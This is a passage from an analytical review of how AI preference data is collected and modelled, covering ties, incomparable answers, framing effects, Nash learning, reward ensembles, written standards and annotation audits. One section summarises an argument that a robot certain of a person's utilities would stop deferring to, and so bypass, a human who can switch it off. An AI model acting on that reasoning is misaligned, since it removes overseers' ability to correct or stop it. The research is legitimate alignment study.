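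Suppose annotators call every comparison with B a tie but prefer A+ to A 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues set Davidson's model so that equally good answers tie half the time. The best fit then gives A+ a score 1.33 higher than B's. It predicts that annotators will prefer A+ to B in 44% of comparisons and call the two tied in 45%, although they actually called them tied every time.

In experiments on translation and summarisation, Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs made ordinary direct preference optimization perform worse, but did not harm the versions based on Rao and Kupper's and Davidson's tie models. They identified ties from similar scores, not from annotators' judgements. For translation, they chose the two outputs with the closest automatic quality scores, and for summarisation, the pair that a trained model scored most similarly. The results therefore support using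 tie models for answers of nearly equal quality, but the experiments did not test answers that are good in conflicting ways. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also lists the lack of human-labelled data with ties as a limitation.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three datasets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site with a tie button. In these datasets, about 30% to 40% of votes were draws. The usual rating systems treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. But models with similar ratings drew hardly more often than models with very different ones, and ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system.

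This is evidence against treating a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good, but it doesn't show that voters found the answers incomparable. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models probably gave the same correct answer. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws than usual, although one would expect them to produce more if conflicts between values were a major cause of draws. People who face such conflicts may choose an answer anyway, or the conflicts may be rare on these sites.

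AI judges may hide ties even more often. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers that people had already judged, and labeled only 4.25% of single-turn cases as ties. The paper links this low rate to more cases where the judge and the human voter chose opposite answers. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge gets a winner for almost every pair, even pairs that people would call ties.

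### Telling a tie from a conflict

The test from the story example, which improves one answer slightly, distinguishes incomparability from exact equality. A tie button complicates this test because people also press the button when two answers are too close to call. A might be just below B and its improved version, A+, just above, with both close enough to B to look tied but far enough apart for people to notice that A+ is better than A.

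Adding a second improvement, A++, solves this problem. Suppose annotators prefer A++ to A+ 95% of the time, and prefer A+ to A just as often. In Rao and Kupper's model, a 95% win rate requires a score gap of $\alpha+2.94$, so A++ is twice that far above A. Wherever B lies, it must be at least $\alpha+2.94$ below A++ or above A. Annotators should therefore prefer A++ to B, or B to A, at least 95% of the time. If they press the tie button in both comparisons instead, no threshold, however wide, can explain their answers.

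The candour and kindness scores used earlier fit this pattern. A scores 7 for candour and 3 for kindness, A+ scores 8 and 4, and B scores 4 and 9. An A++ with 9 and 5 is better than both A and A+ but still less kind than B, so the annotator cannot rank it against B either. The improvements must be large enough to notice but small enough that B remains kinder, since an A++ with 12 and 10 would beat B on both.

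Some evidence from choice experiments suggests that people's behaviour can distinguish indifference from indecision. Gerasimou (2021) found that indifference accounted for up to 19% of comparisons on average. Models of incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22% of participants, and those choices typically showed distinct patterns for indifference and indecision. Nobody appears to have run the two-step test on chatbot answers.

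### When a rational annotator looks irrational

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argued in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) that forced labels can make a rational person look error-prone, and that this could lead an AI system to bypass human supervision.

Their annotator has two utility functions, such as candour and kindness. When forced to choose between answers that conflict, the annotator puts a weight $w$ on candour and $1-w$ on kindness, then picks the answer with the higher total. The weight varies randomly from one choice to the next around an average of $t$. If A leads B by $\Delta_1$ on candour and by $\Delta_2$ on kindness (a negative number if A is less kind), the chance of choosing A is approximately

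$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1+(1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ measures how much the weight varies. The numerator is A's average lead. The denominator acts as random error, which is larger when the two functions disagree more. A+ leads A by 1 on both functions, so there is no error and the annotator always chooses A+. A leads B by 3 on candour and trails by 6 on kindness, so the same annotator can seem careless.

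The rest of the argument concerns a robot that learns a person's utilities from such choices and tries to maximise them. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can approve the action or switch the robot off. If the person never errs, deferring is never worse than acting. But if the robot is certain that A is better and expects the person to approve A only 80% of the time, deferring means losing A the other 20% of the time. A robot that is certain of the person's utilities will therefore never defer to someone who appears to make random errors. If the person may say that two options are incomparable, the apparent errors disappear, and deferring is again never worse than acting.

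The conclusion depends heavily on the robot's certainty. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that is unsure of the person's utilities may still defer to someone who makes errors. Recording uncertainty could therefore prevent much of the harm, even with forced labels. Letting the person answer "cannot compare" does not restore supervision if the person also makes ordinary mistakes and the robot remains certain. Both conditions matter because annotators do make mistakes and an ordinary reward model gives a single score with no measure of uncertainty.

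It is also debatable whether annotators choose this way. An annotator with an intended weight $t$ has a nearly complete ranking, given by the weighted average, but applies it unsteadily. In the example, A beats B whenever the weight on candour is above 2/3, and A+ beats B whenever it is above 5/9. If the weights cluster around 2/3, A and B are chosen equally often, but A+ beats B most of the time, as it would if A and B were equally good. Improving A to A+ makes no difference only if the weight rarely falls between 5/9 and 2/3, for example if it is sometimes very high and sometimes very low. Benavoli and colleagues say that other ways of resolving a conflict also make people look error-prone, which is plausible, since any random choice between incomparable options will sometimes reverse.

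The paper concludes that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because annotators cannot report incomparability. That conclusion is broader than the proof, which covers a robot deciding whether to defer, while most comparison labels train a chatbot to write answers. One part of the argument still applies to chatbots. A Bradley-Terry model assumes a single fixed level of noise, so it treats a hard conflict between values as a small difference in quality.

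### Does a deployed system need a complete ranking?

A developer could reply that none of this matters much in practice. The writer who asks whether the story is ready needs an answer, and the system cannot withhold one just because annotators contradicted themselves. The objection has some force against Benavoli and colleagues' robot, which takes no action when its options are incomparable. A chatbot that gave no answer whenever candour and kindness conflicted would be useless.

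But a system can choose an answer without ranking all of them. Benavoli and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure that people also seem to use. The system first removes every answer that another candidate beats on all the utility functions, as in Sen's maximisation, then picks from the rest by some other method. It could pick between A+ and B by tossing a coin, following a house style, or asking the writer which kind of feedback would help, none of which requires determining whether A+ is better than B.

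The removal rule also works in batches. A system can discard the beaten answers from one batch, add the rest to the next, and finish with the same set as if it had compared everything at once. Developers have to choose how strict the rule should be. If a compromise answer scores 6 on both candour and kindness, the removal rule keeps it because no other answer beats it on both. A stricter rule that keeps only answers ranked first by at least one function would drop it, because A+ is more candid and B is kinder.

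The developer might answer that the model ends up with a ranking anyway, because a language model must give every answer a probability. This is partly right, because for any policy that gives every answer some chance, we can compute a score that the policy maximises, $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. If a model that started with equal probabilities now writes A+ and B 49.5% of the time each and A 1% of the time, that score ranks A+ equal to B, and A below both.

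This score describes the system's behaviour, not the annotators' preferences, since they never ranked B above A. It can also change when the candidates improve. If A++ replaces A+, the system can still choose the candid answer half the time, and the scores inferred from its behaviour would then be equal for A++ and B. With fixed scores, A++ would have to score higher than A+, so the system would choose B less often.

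Developers may have good reasons to settle on either candour or kindness. Two writers who submit equally weak stories might reasonably object if one gets blunt criticism and the other gets encouragement on a coin toss. A rule that favours candour for people preparing a submission would treat them alike, and users could read it and dispute it. When the developer instead fits one score to forced choices, whether candour or kindness wins can depend on which versions of each answer happened to be in the dataset.

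## Training targets that do not need a complete order

A developer who fits one score to forced choices gets a complete ranking of answers, whether or not the annotators had one. Economists, philosophers and machine learning researchers have proposed targets that don't require a complete ranking. Most of these targets require another way to choose among the acceptable answers, and several still depend on how the developer asks annotators for their preferences.

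### Keeping only what every way of asking agrees on

People whose choices depend on how the options are presented may still choose consistently between many pairs. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes relying only on those pairs. Under its definition, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if, in every situation that counts, they never pick the second when the first is available.

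Suppose an annotator judges the candid answer A, its improved version A+, the kind answer B, and C, an abusive version of A.

| Pair | Side-by-side choice | Separate ratings | Choice, with kindness listed first in the instructions | Unambiguous choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+ and B | A+ | A+ | B | None |
| A and B | A | B | B | None |
| C and any other | The other | The other | The other | The other |

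The annotator has a complete ranking in every frame. Combining the frames leaves A+ above A, C at the bottom, and B unranked against both A and A+. These are the same incomplete preferences as in the story example, although this annotator never hesitated.

Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version of this. If the choices in each frame maximise a utility function, and any set of options can appear in any frame, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another exactly when the first has higher utility in every frame. This has the same form as the multi-utility representation, with one function per frame instead of one per value.

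They also prove that unambiguous choices never form a cycle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Offered all three, this person would have to pick one, but could not pick A because C is available, B because A is, or C because B is. The proof uses choices from larger sets as well as from pairs. Comparison labels usually cover only pairs, so they could still contain a cycle, but only if it appeared in every frame.

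For a given list of frames, the target is unique and rarely circular. Adding a frame can remove rankings but cannot add or reverse any.

Ranking a pair only when every frame agrees may leave few pairs ranked. If frames produced unrelated orders, three of them would agree on 25% of pairs and ten on 0.2%. Real frames should agree more often, but figures from Bansal and colleagues' study of chatbot answers imply that ratings and pairwise choices picked the same winner in only about 27% of pairs. A tie in either method is enough to leave a pair unranked. Different workers gave the ratings and the choices, so a single person's judgments would probably agree more often. Bernheim and Rangel also define a weaker relation that allows ties in some frames. It would rank about 72% of the pairs in that study, but it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

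"Never" is also a strict condition for data that contain mistakes. If an annotator with a firm preference answers wrongly 5% of the time and judges a pair ten times in each of three frames, there is only a 21% chance that all 30 answers will match the preference. A developer would probably require a clear majority in each frame instead, but the proof does not cover that rule.

Someone must also decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would mean the same if another person made the choice. A car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. An answer's position on the annotator's screen is relevant only to the act of choosing, so it is part of the frame. By this test, length and headings are part of the answer, because the user receives them.

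Some frames may deserve no weight. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices people make when they misunderstand their options, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before stepping into the road. In annotation, that could justify dropping choices made by people who overlooked a factual error. Bernheim and Rangel are wary of favoring whichever option people choose in most frames, because anyone can invent more variations of a frame, and people may understand the options best in a rare one. Asking annotators which frame they trust may not settle the matter, since their answers may also depend on the wording.

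Bernheim and Rangel wrote for economists who evaluate policies. A developer could apply their idea by collecting each comparison in several frames and keeping only the pairs in which the same response wins in every frame. But an ordinary reward model trained on those pairs would still rank the responses in the discarded pairs.

### Several reward functions and a rule for exclusion

A developer can leave B unranked by training several reward functions and excluding an answer only if another candidate beats it on all of them. If there is one function for each frame, this rule applies the unambiguous choice relation. If there is one function for candour and one for kindness, the rule applies the annotator's incomplete preferences, but the way the questions are asked can still distort either function.

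At least one answer always remains, because the top answer on any one function cannot be beaten on that function. The number remaining grows quickly with the number of functions. If the functions ranked 64 candidates in unrelated orders, two functions would leave about 5 on average, three about 12 and five about 33. Functions that tend to agree would exclude more, but a developer who adds a function for every value someone mentions may exclude little except plainly bad answers.

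Clicks alone are poor evidence for such a set of functions, since an even split can come from equality, conflict or guessing. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let a simulated chooser keep both options when neither scored higher on both hidden utility functions. From 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovered how each function ranked the options. Those rankings are enough to apply the exclusion rule, but they don't show how much kindness to give up for a gain in candour.

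Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry formula to the four possible labels. With two functions, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first answer's lead over the second under each function. The probability of each label is proportional to $e^{h}$, where $h$ is as follows.

| Label | $h$ |
|---|---|
| First answer better | $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| Second answer better | $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
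| Equally good | $a$ |
| Cannot compare | $b+c\,\lvert\delta_1-\delta_2\rvert/\sqrt{2}$ |

The constants $a$ and $b$ set how readily the annotator uses the last two labels, and $c$ sets how sensitive the annotator is to conflict. This example uses $a=0.5$, $b=0$ and $c=1$, with the earlier scores for candour and kindness (7 and 3 for A, 8 and 4 for A+, 4 and 9 for B). The formula gives "cannot compare" a 99% chance when B is paired with either A or A+. When A+ is paired with A, "cannot compare" falls to 17%, and the most likely label, at 47%, is that A+ is better. The formula can therefore represent A+ as a small improvement on A while leaving B unranked against both, which a single score cannot do.

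This flexibility makes training harder. A "cannot compare" label fits equally well whether the first function favours A and the second favours B, or the reverse. Halfway between these two solutions, neither function favours either answer, and the label fits badly. Drago and colleagues prove that every model meeting their basic requirements has this difficulty, so training can settle on a poor solution. They also assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are.

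The exclusion rule does not select among the answers that remain. If training only penalises excluded answers, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the others in their original proportions. If the starting model wrote B twice as often as A+, the trained model would too. The starting model's earlier training would so determine the balance between candour and kindness, unless the developer added a rule or asked the user.

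Researchers have used similar ideas to train language models, but with automatic rewards. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, to call software tools. Each answer received separate rewards for correctness, length and, in one setting, format. An earlier method discards any answer that is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. Xu and colleagues found that 87% to 88% of the discarded answers were still clearly better or worse than another answer in the group, meaning that one of the two scored higher on at least one reward and no lower on any other.

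Whether an answer was discarded also depended on the other answers in its group. When the researchers enlarged the groups from 4 answers to 64, this decision changed for 16% of answers with two rewards and 27% with three. Comparing two answers directly avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues added the clear comparisons to the training, and their models beat those trained with three existing methods on API-Bank, a test of tool use. But the main part of the training still added up the rewards with equal weights, so it still ranked answers on which the rewards conflicted. The experiment supports learning from agreement among rewards, but it did not test leaving the other pairs unranked.

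*ParetoHqD* (2025) instead fine-tunes language models on answers that no other answer beats on every reward. The paper reports that all but one of the competing methods produced broken text in more than 30% of their responses, while its own method largely avoided this problem. It attributes the failures to adding conflicting rewards together.

Different reward functions do not always represent different values. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that they scored the same answers differently. Excluding an answer only when all ten models rank it below another would guard against errors in estimating the scores. It would not identify conflicts like the one between candour and kindness, because all ten models could encode the same trade-off between them.

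### Learning pairwise probabilities without a score

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, a model takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. It does not have to derive this probability from separate scores. The training target is a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. It takes its name from the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. As Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, set out, training solves

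$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\nu}\big[U(y,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\nu$ is an opposing policy and $U(y,y')$ measures how strongly people prefer $y$ to $y'$, for example as the preference rate minus one half. The other terms keep both policies close to the starting model.

A finite set of answers always has such a policy, even when preferences are circular. Suppose the rhymed goldfish poem beats the loose one 90% of the time, the loose one beats a haiku 60% of the time, and the haiku beats the rhymed poem 60% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the rhymed poem first because it has the highest average win rate. Without the penalties, the Nash policy writes the haiku two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time.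 Each poem wins half its comparisons against that mixture.

This may not be an improvement. The haiku dominates the output although its average win rate is lower than the rhymed poem's. Koriyama and Liang point out that preparing for the strongest possible opponent is a pessimistic way to train a model, and that it isn't always clear why a developer should want it.

The method does better with the story example, in which annotators prefer A+ to A 95% of the time and split evenly when either is paired with B. Without the penalties, any mixture of A+ and B qualifies as a target, while A is excluded, as it is under the exclusion rule. With the penalties, there is only one target, which depends on the starting model. If $\beta=0.1$ and the starting probabilities are equal, the ideal trained model writes A+ 52% of the time, B 43% and A 4%. The single-score model in the earlier calculation wrote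 A+ about 760 times as often as B.

A "cannot compare" button is also more useful with a pairwise model. If the developer records each "cannot compare" answer as half a vote for each side, the model can keep the even split without changing what it has learned about A+ and A, which a single set of scores could not do.

But the pairwise model must still give a probability for every pair, whether or not annotators had a preference. If annotators who can't compare A with B all choose A for its candour when they have to click, the model learns that A always wins. The target also depends on how annotators are asked. If clicks and ratings produce opposite orders, they will lead to different Nash policies, and the method gives no reason to prefer either.

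Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning by fine-tuning a language model to summarise text. Later researchers have changed the game or the algorithm. Some drop the penalties, and others let one player move first or use more than two players. Raheja and Pochhi describe an algorithm called EGPO, in which the latest policy approaches the equilibrium, so the developer doesn't need to average over earlier policies.

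Koriyama and Liang replace the game with repeated revision. Their method starts with one answer and samples another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one, and repeats this until the proportions of different answers settle. They prove that this method, Nash learning and ordinary RLHF have the same solution when a separate score for each answer explains the pairwise utilities. When preferences are only slightly circular, two rounds of revision make most of the correction to ordinary RLHF. These changes affect how a system uses pairwise preferences, which still come from the same clicks.

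### Keeping several orderings

A developer can also keep several reward functions and give each a weight, instead of replacing scores with pairwise probabilities. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such a collection calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

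A calibrated collection can reproduce the story labels exactly. One ordering puts A+ first, A second and B last, another puts B first, A+ second and A last, and each gets a weight of 47.5%. The same two orderings with A and A+ swapped get 2.5% each. A+ then beats A 95% of the time, and B beats each of them 50% of the time.

If annotators have complete orderings, an exact match always exists, because the developer could give each annotator a separate reward function. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find an exact match in general, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. A small collection of reward functions can still come close. The number needed to keep the average squared error below $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

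More seriously, different mixtures of rankings can produce the same pairwise labels. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. They split evenly on every pair, but so would a population in which half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. A system that samples a reward function and gives its favourite answer would never give B in the first case, but would give it half the time in the second. Asking annotators to rank all three answers would distinguish these populations. Halpern and colleagues accept that pairwise labels can't recover the true mixture, and aim for any collection of reward functions that matches the labels.

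Halpern and colleagues built each collection in their experiments one reward model at a time, training each new model on the errors that the earlier ones had left. The collections matched annotators' vote shares more closely than the best possible single ordering could. To turn a collection into chatbot behaviour, they propose training a language model for each reward function. A product could then show several answers, combine them, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. The writer with the weak story might find it more useful to see both a candid and a kind answer than to receive one of them by chance.

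The approach still assumes that each annotator strictly prefers one answer in every pair. If someone can't compare A with B but has to choose, their choice still counts as a preference. A reward function in the collection can also reflect the labelling interface rather than a point of view. For example, if half the labels came from a screen that favoured long answers, and nobody recorded which half, one reward function might represent that screen's bias. A system that sampled from the collection would then sometimes favour long answers for that reason.

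Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied the choices of language models instead of people. They asked seven models to compare pairs from four sets of 50 items (jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives), and varied the wording and order of the questions. The models' choices were more inconsistent than random error around one ordering could explain, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

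They then fitted several Bradley-Terry orderings at once, each with its own allowance for random choices. This mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single ordering. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, the fit used the equivalent of 2.6 equally weighted orderings.

However, better prediction does not mean that each ordering represents a value. OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations fitted the equivalent of 4.9 orderings, even though every question had a correct answer, so at least some of these orderings must reflect errors or habits of answering. The method also became less reliable with five orderings in tests on simulated data. The study did not train a language model on the orderings it found, so its results support using mixtures to describe choices more than using them as training targets.

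### Standards for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should not use preferences as the target for broad AI systems. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change with context. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and a specialised system should meet those of its task. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards.

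In the story example, a standard might require feedback to identify the most serious weakness, suggest a fix and avoid insulting the writer. An annotator would then judge whether an answer meets each requirement, rather than which answer is better overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current practice for confusing these two kinds of judgment. Someone who cannot rank A+ against B may still agree that A+ identifies the weakness and B doesn't.

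Such a standard need not rank every answer. Several very different replies could meet it, and the system could give any of them. But if the requirements conflict, there may be no reply that meets them all. For example, if one rule requires complete frankness and another forbids discouraging a beginner, there may be no acceptable reply to a hopeless story. People would then have to decide which rule has priority, and they may find that choice as hard as the one between A and B.

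Writing the standard can raise the same problem as collecting labels. People who first discuss writers misled by false praise may draft a different rule from people who first discuss beginners who gave up after harsh criticism. The final text may also depend on which draft they start from. This is an inference from research on framing and constructed preferences, not a finding about groups that write standards for AI. Negotiation could reduce the effect, because participants have to give reasons and can object to one another's framing. But a group could also settle on whichever proposal it heard first.

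Applying the standard also depends on people's judgments. Annotators may disagree about whether a mild criticism identifies the most serious weakness, and the same annotator may judge a reply differently when it appears alone than when it appears beside a blunter one. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who read "helpful" as either informative or emotionally supportive. More specific requirements would help with this ambiguity. They would also let a developer find out which requirement people disagree about, whereas a single overall preference combines them all.

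Standards do not remove the difficulty of combining judgments either. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each written principle as a voter who compares answers. They build on a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about linear reward models, which score an answer with a weighted sum of its features. Even the best-fitting model of this kind can score one answer above another that is better under every principle, for example one that is both more helpful and less toxic. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that such a model can also contradict a majority. A developer who writes good principles and then fits one score to the resulting rankings could therefore lose even the rankings on which all the principles agree. The exclusion rule would keep those if the developer applied it to the separate rankings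 from each principle.

Claude's constitution is a practical example of training a language model towards a written document. But a company's constitution differs from a standard that everyone affected has negotiated, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda rather than a tested method. Researchers could learn more by having several groups each write a standard for the same role after different opening discussions, training a model on each standard and comparing the models' replies to the same weak story.

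## Designing elicitation when asking helps to make the preference

Written standards, sets of reward functions and pairwise models still depend on people's answers to a developer's questions. The developer can measure how much the way of asking changes those answers. Where the effect is large, the developer can also design the questions to help people form a preference they can defend.

### An audit inside an annotation project

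Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice, so nobody can check afterwards whether the judgments are stable. A developer has to build these checks into data collection from the start.

Suppose 50 annotators each compare 200 pairs of answers at $1 a comparison, for a total of $10,000. (The prices and results here are invented.) Some days later, each annotator gets 24 of those pairs again, mixed in with new work. Six pairs are unchanged, six come with reworded instructions that mean the same thing, and six have the two answers swapped between the left and right sides of the screen. For the other six, the annotator rates each answer alone, at 50 cents a rating, and repeats the ratings on another day.

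| Judgments compared | Pairs | Extra cost | Same answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and repeated choice | 300 | $300 | 80% |
| Choice and choice with reworded instructions | 300 | $300 | 78% |
| Choice and choice with sides swapped | 300 | $300 | 72% |
| Choice and ratings | 300 | $300 | 62% |
| Ratings and repeated ratings | The same 300 | $300 | 78% |

The audit adds $1,500, or 15% of the budget. Its precision depends on the number of audited pairs rather than the size of the project, so a project ten times as large could get the same precision for the same $1,500, or 1.5% of its budget. Each percentage estimated from the audit has a margin of error of about 5 points, and somewhat more if each annotator's judgments tend to go the same way.

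Compared with the unchanged pairs, rewording made no detectable difference, while swapping sides lowered agreement by 8 points, which is probably a real effect. If choices and ratings were noisy reports of the same ranking, they would agree about 79% of the time, given how well each agrees with itself. They agree only 62% of the time, so the response mode matters, though the audit doesn't show which mode to trust.

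The baseline itself is ambiguous. Agreement of 80% could mean that annotators have firm preferences on 60% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. It could also mean that they lean one way on every pair and follow that lean 89% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues treat low agreement on repeated items as a sign of non-attitudes, but a third judgment would not separate these explanations, because both predict three identical answers for 70% of pairs. With a fourth judgment they predict 65% and 62% respectively, and detecting that gap would take about 1,000 pairs. Reading the pairs on which people changed their answers takes less work. Reversals between two near-identical greetings suggest that people had no view, whereas reversals between two serious answers to a hard question suggest that they weighed the answers differently each time.

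Six repeats are also too few to judge individual annotators. Even if all 50 had a true agreement rate of 80%, about five would reverse their choice on at least three of the six by chance.

None of these checks would catch annotators who each interpret "helpful" consistently but differently from one another. For this problem, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools, including a statistical test of whether an item works differently for different groups of people and interviews about how annotators understood the criteria. The interviewer should ask what "helpful" means to them rather than why they clicked, since many people in Wu's swap experiment fluently explained choices they had not made. The audit would also miss any influence common to all its conditions. If every version shows formatted text on a large screen, a liking for tables will look like a stable preference even if it depends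 on that display.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking everything would cost too much, so they argue for checking small repeated subsets instead. They say nobody yet knows how little checking is enough to improve the data.

### Building a preference on purpose

Economists met a similar problem in contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask how much people would pay to protect a lake or clean up the air. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that people care a great deal about such things but have no dollar figure in mind for them. They cited a study in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, compared with a standard financial loss of $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the groups put an alcohol-related death at 0.91 and 0.89 times their standard. They agreed closely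 on which deaths were worse, with a correlation of 0.94, but the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of about 100.

Gregory and colleagues concluded that survey designers should work less like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and more like architects, who help to build something sound. Because there is no existing value to check the result against, they judge the procedure, which should cover everything that matters to people, leave out what is irrelevant, and not require people to be experts on the facts. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) extended the comparison by proposing a "building code" for such measurements. The paper adds that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A developer predicting what users will click on should make the question resemble what users will see, while one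 deciding how a system ought to give feedback has more reason to slow people down.

Under Gregory and colleagues' method, writers, editors and teachers would list what matters in feedback before anyone compares the two replies about the short story, candid A and kind B. Suppose they list identifying the main fault, encouraging the writer and suggesting a next step. Annotators would then score each reply from 0 to 100 on each of these.

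| Answer | Main fault | Encouragement | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 50 |

The annotator also has to weigh the considerations. Suppose they decide that going from 0 to 100 on the main fault matters twice as much as the same improvement in encouragement, which matters twice as much as the same improvement in the next step. The weights are then 4, 2 and 1, and A wins by 69 to 56.

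These statements imply that the main fault matters four times as much as the next step, so the interviewer asks whether it does. If the annotator answers that it matters only twice as much, one of the three statements has to change. If the annotator withdraws the first, the weights become 2, 2 and 1, and B wins by 62 to 60. If they withdraw either of the others, A wins by about 13 points. The check exposes a contradiction that a click would have hidden, but the annotator still has to decide how to resolve it.

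The last step is to vary the weights and see whether the result changes. B wins here only if encouragement counts at least about as much as the main fault. An annotator who finds weights on both sides of that threshold acceptable has an incomplete preference, and a developer should record the range instead of forcing a single total. The annotator could also answer a different kind of question, such as which reply they would want a friend to receive. If that answer conflicts with the total, they would revisit the scores and weights.

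Gregory and colleagues would do this with fewer than 100 people in small groups, whereas ordinary surveys use hundreds or thousands. Such interviews would be too expensive for 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, but a developer could hold them for a few common conflicts, such as the one between candour and kindness, and write the results into the standard for the system's role.

### Whether deliberation makes judgments more stable

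Evidence for this approach is limited. Gregory and colleagues knew of no case of anyone using their full method to value an environmental resource. They cite a 1977 review by Robyn Dawes, who found that simple combinations of judgments about something's parts accurately predict known values of the whole. They also cite encouraging evidence from 1975 that scoring considerations separately reduced disagreement between polarised groups, though they call for more research. Neither finding shows that people would give the same answer a month later. Groups can also converge because the procedure steered them all in the same direction.

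Trying harder is not enough to make people consistent. Slovic describes how the economist Robert Reilly put the money at stake on a desk in front of participants and increased the possible losses. Preference reversals became somewhat less common but did not disappear. As in the auctions described earlier, removing them took repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An interviewer can give annotators feedback by pointing out contradictions in their weights. Penalties would be a bad idea, because an annotator could avoid them by memorising earlier answers.

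Deliberation can also produce confidence that doesn't last. Like the students choosing between two jobs, an annotator might leave a long interview convinced that candour matters most, then gradually return to their earlier view.

A useful experiment would randomly assign annotators to choose immediately, write down reasons before choosing, or go through the guided scoring. All would judge the same pairs again a month later, some in a new response mode. Within the guided group, half would discuss encouragement first and half would discuss the main fault first. If the guided judgments held up a month later but depended on which topic came first, the guided scoring would have made people's preferences more stable without making them less arbitrary.

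### Training annotators to fit the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to get people to follow the preference rule that a learning algorithm assumes they follow. In their experiments, participants compared short routes in a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, and in one version it gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. An algorithm might assume that people judge a route by the points collected along it, called partial return, or by regret, which is how far the moves fall short of the best ones available. A route that picks up coins while heading away from the goal can have both a higher partial return and a higher regret than the route it is compared with.

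The researchers tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each route's points or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise judging by it. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". Each intervention had a control group.

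| Intervention | People per group | Closer to judging by points? | Closer to judging by decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, then switch games | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the number is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the rewards that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Developers could teach people a decision rule in practice, but what people learned did not always carry over to a new game. When people learned the decision rule in the driving game and then judged routes in a spaceship game, their judgments fitted the rule no better than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both a demanding calculation and a new game wore people out. These participants reported more trouble concentrating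 and following the rule than those who had learned to count points. The control group's judgments were also already close to the decision rule, which left less room for improvement.

The researchers also tried two new questions in a version of the game with random teleports. Neither significantly moved people towards its intended rule, and one moved them towards a different rule. A developer who rewords a question therefore needs to measure the effect of the new wording.

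The algorithm did not always learn a better reward function when people followed the taught rule more closely. In the game used for teaching, it did worse with judgments from people taught to count points than with judgments from people who had no teaching, although the paper's conclusion says that all the training helped. After the switch to the spaceship game, the algorithm learned more from both taught groups than from the control group, even though one taught group had not moved closer to its rule. Most groups had nine or ten people, each giving about 50 judgments, so the significance tests probably overstate how sure we can be about people in general.

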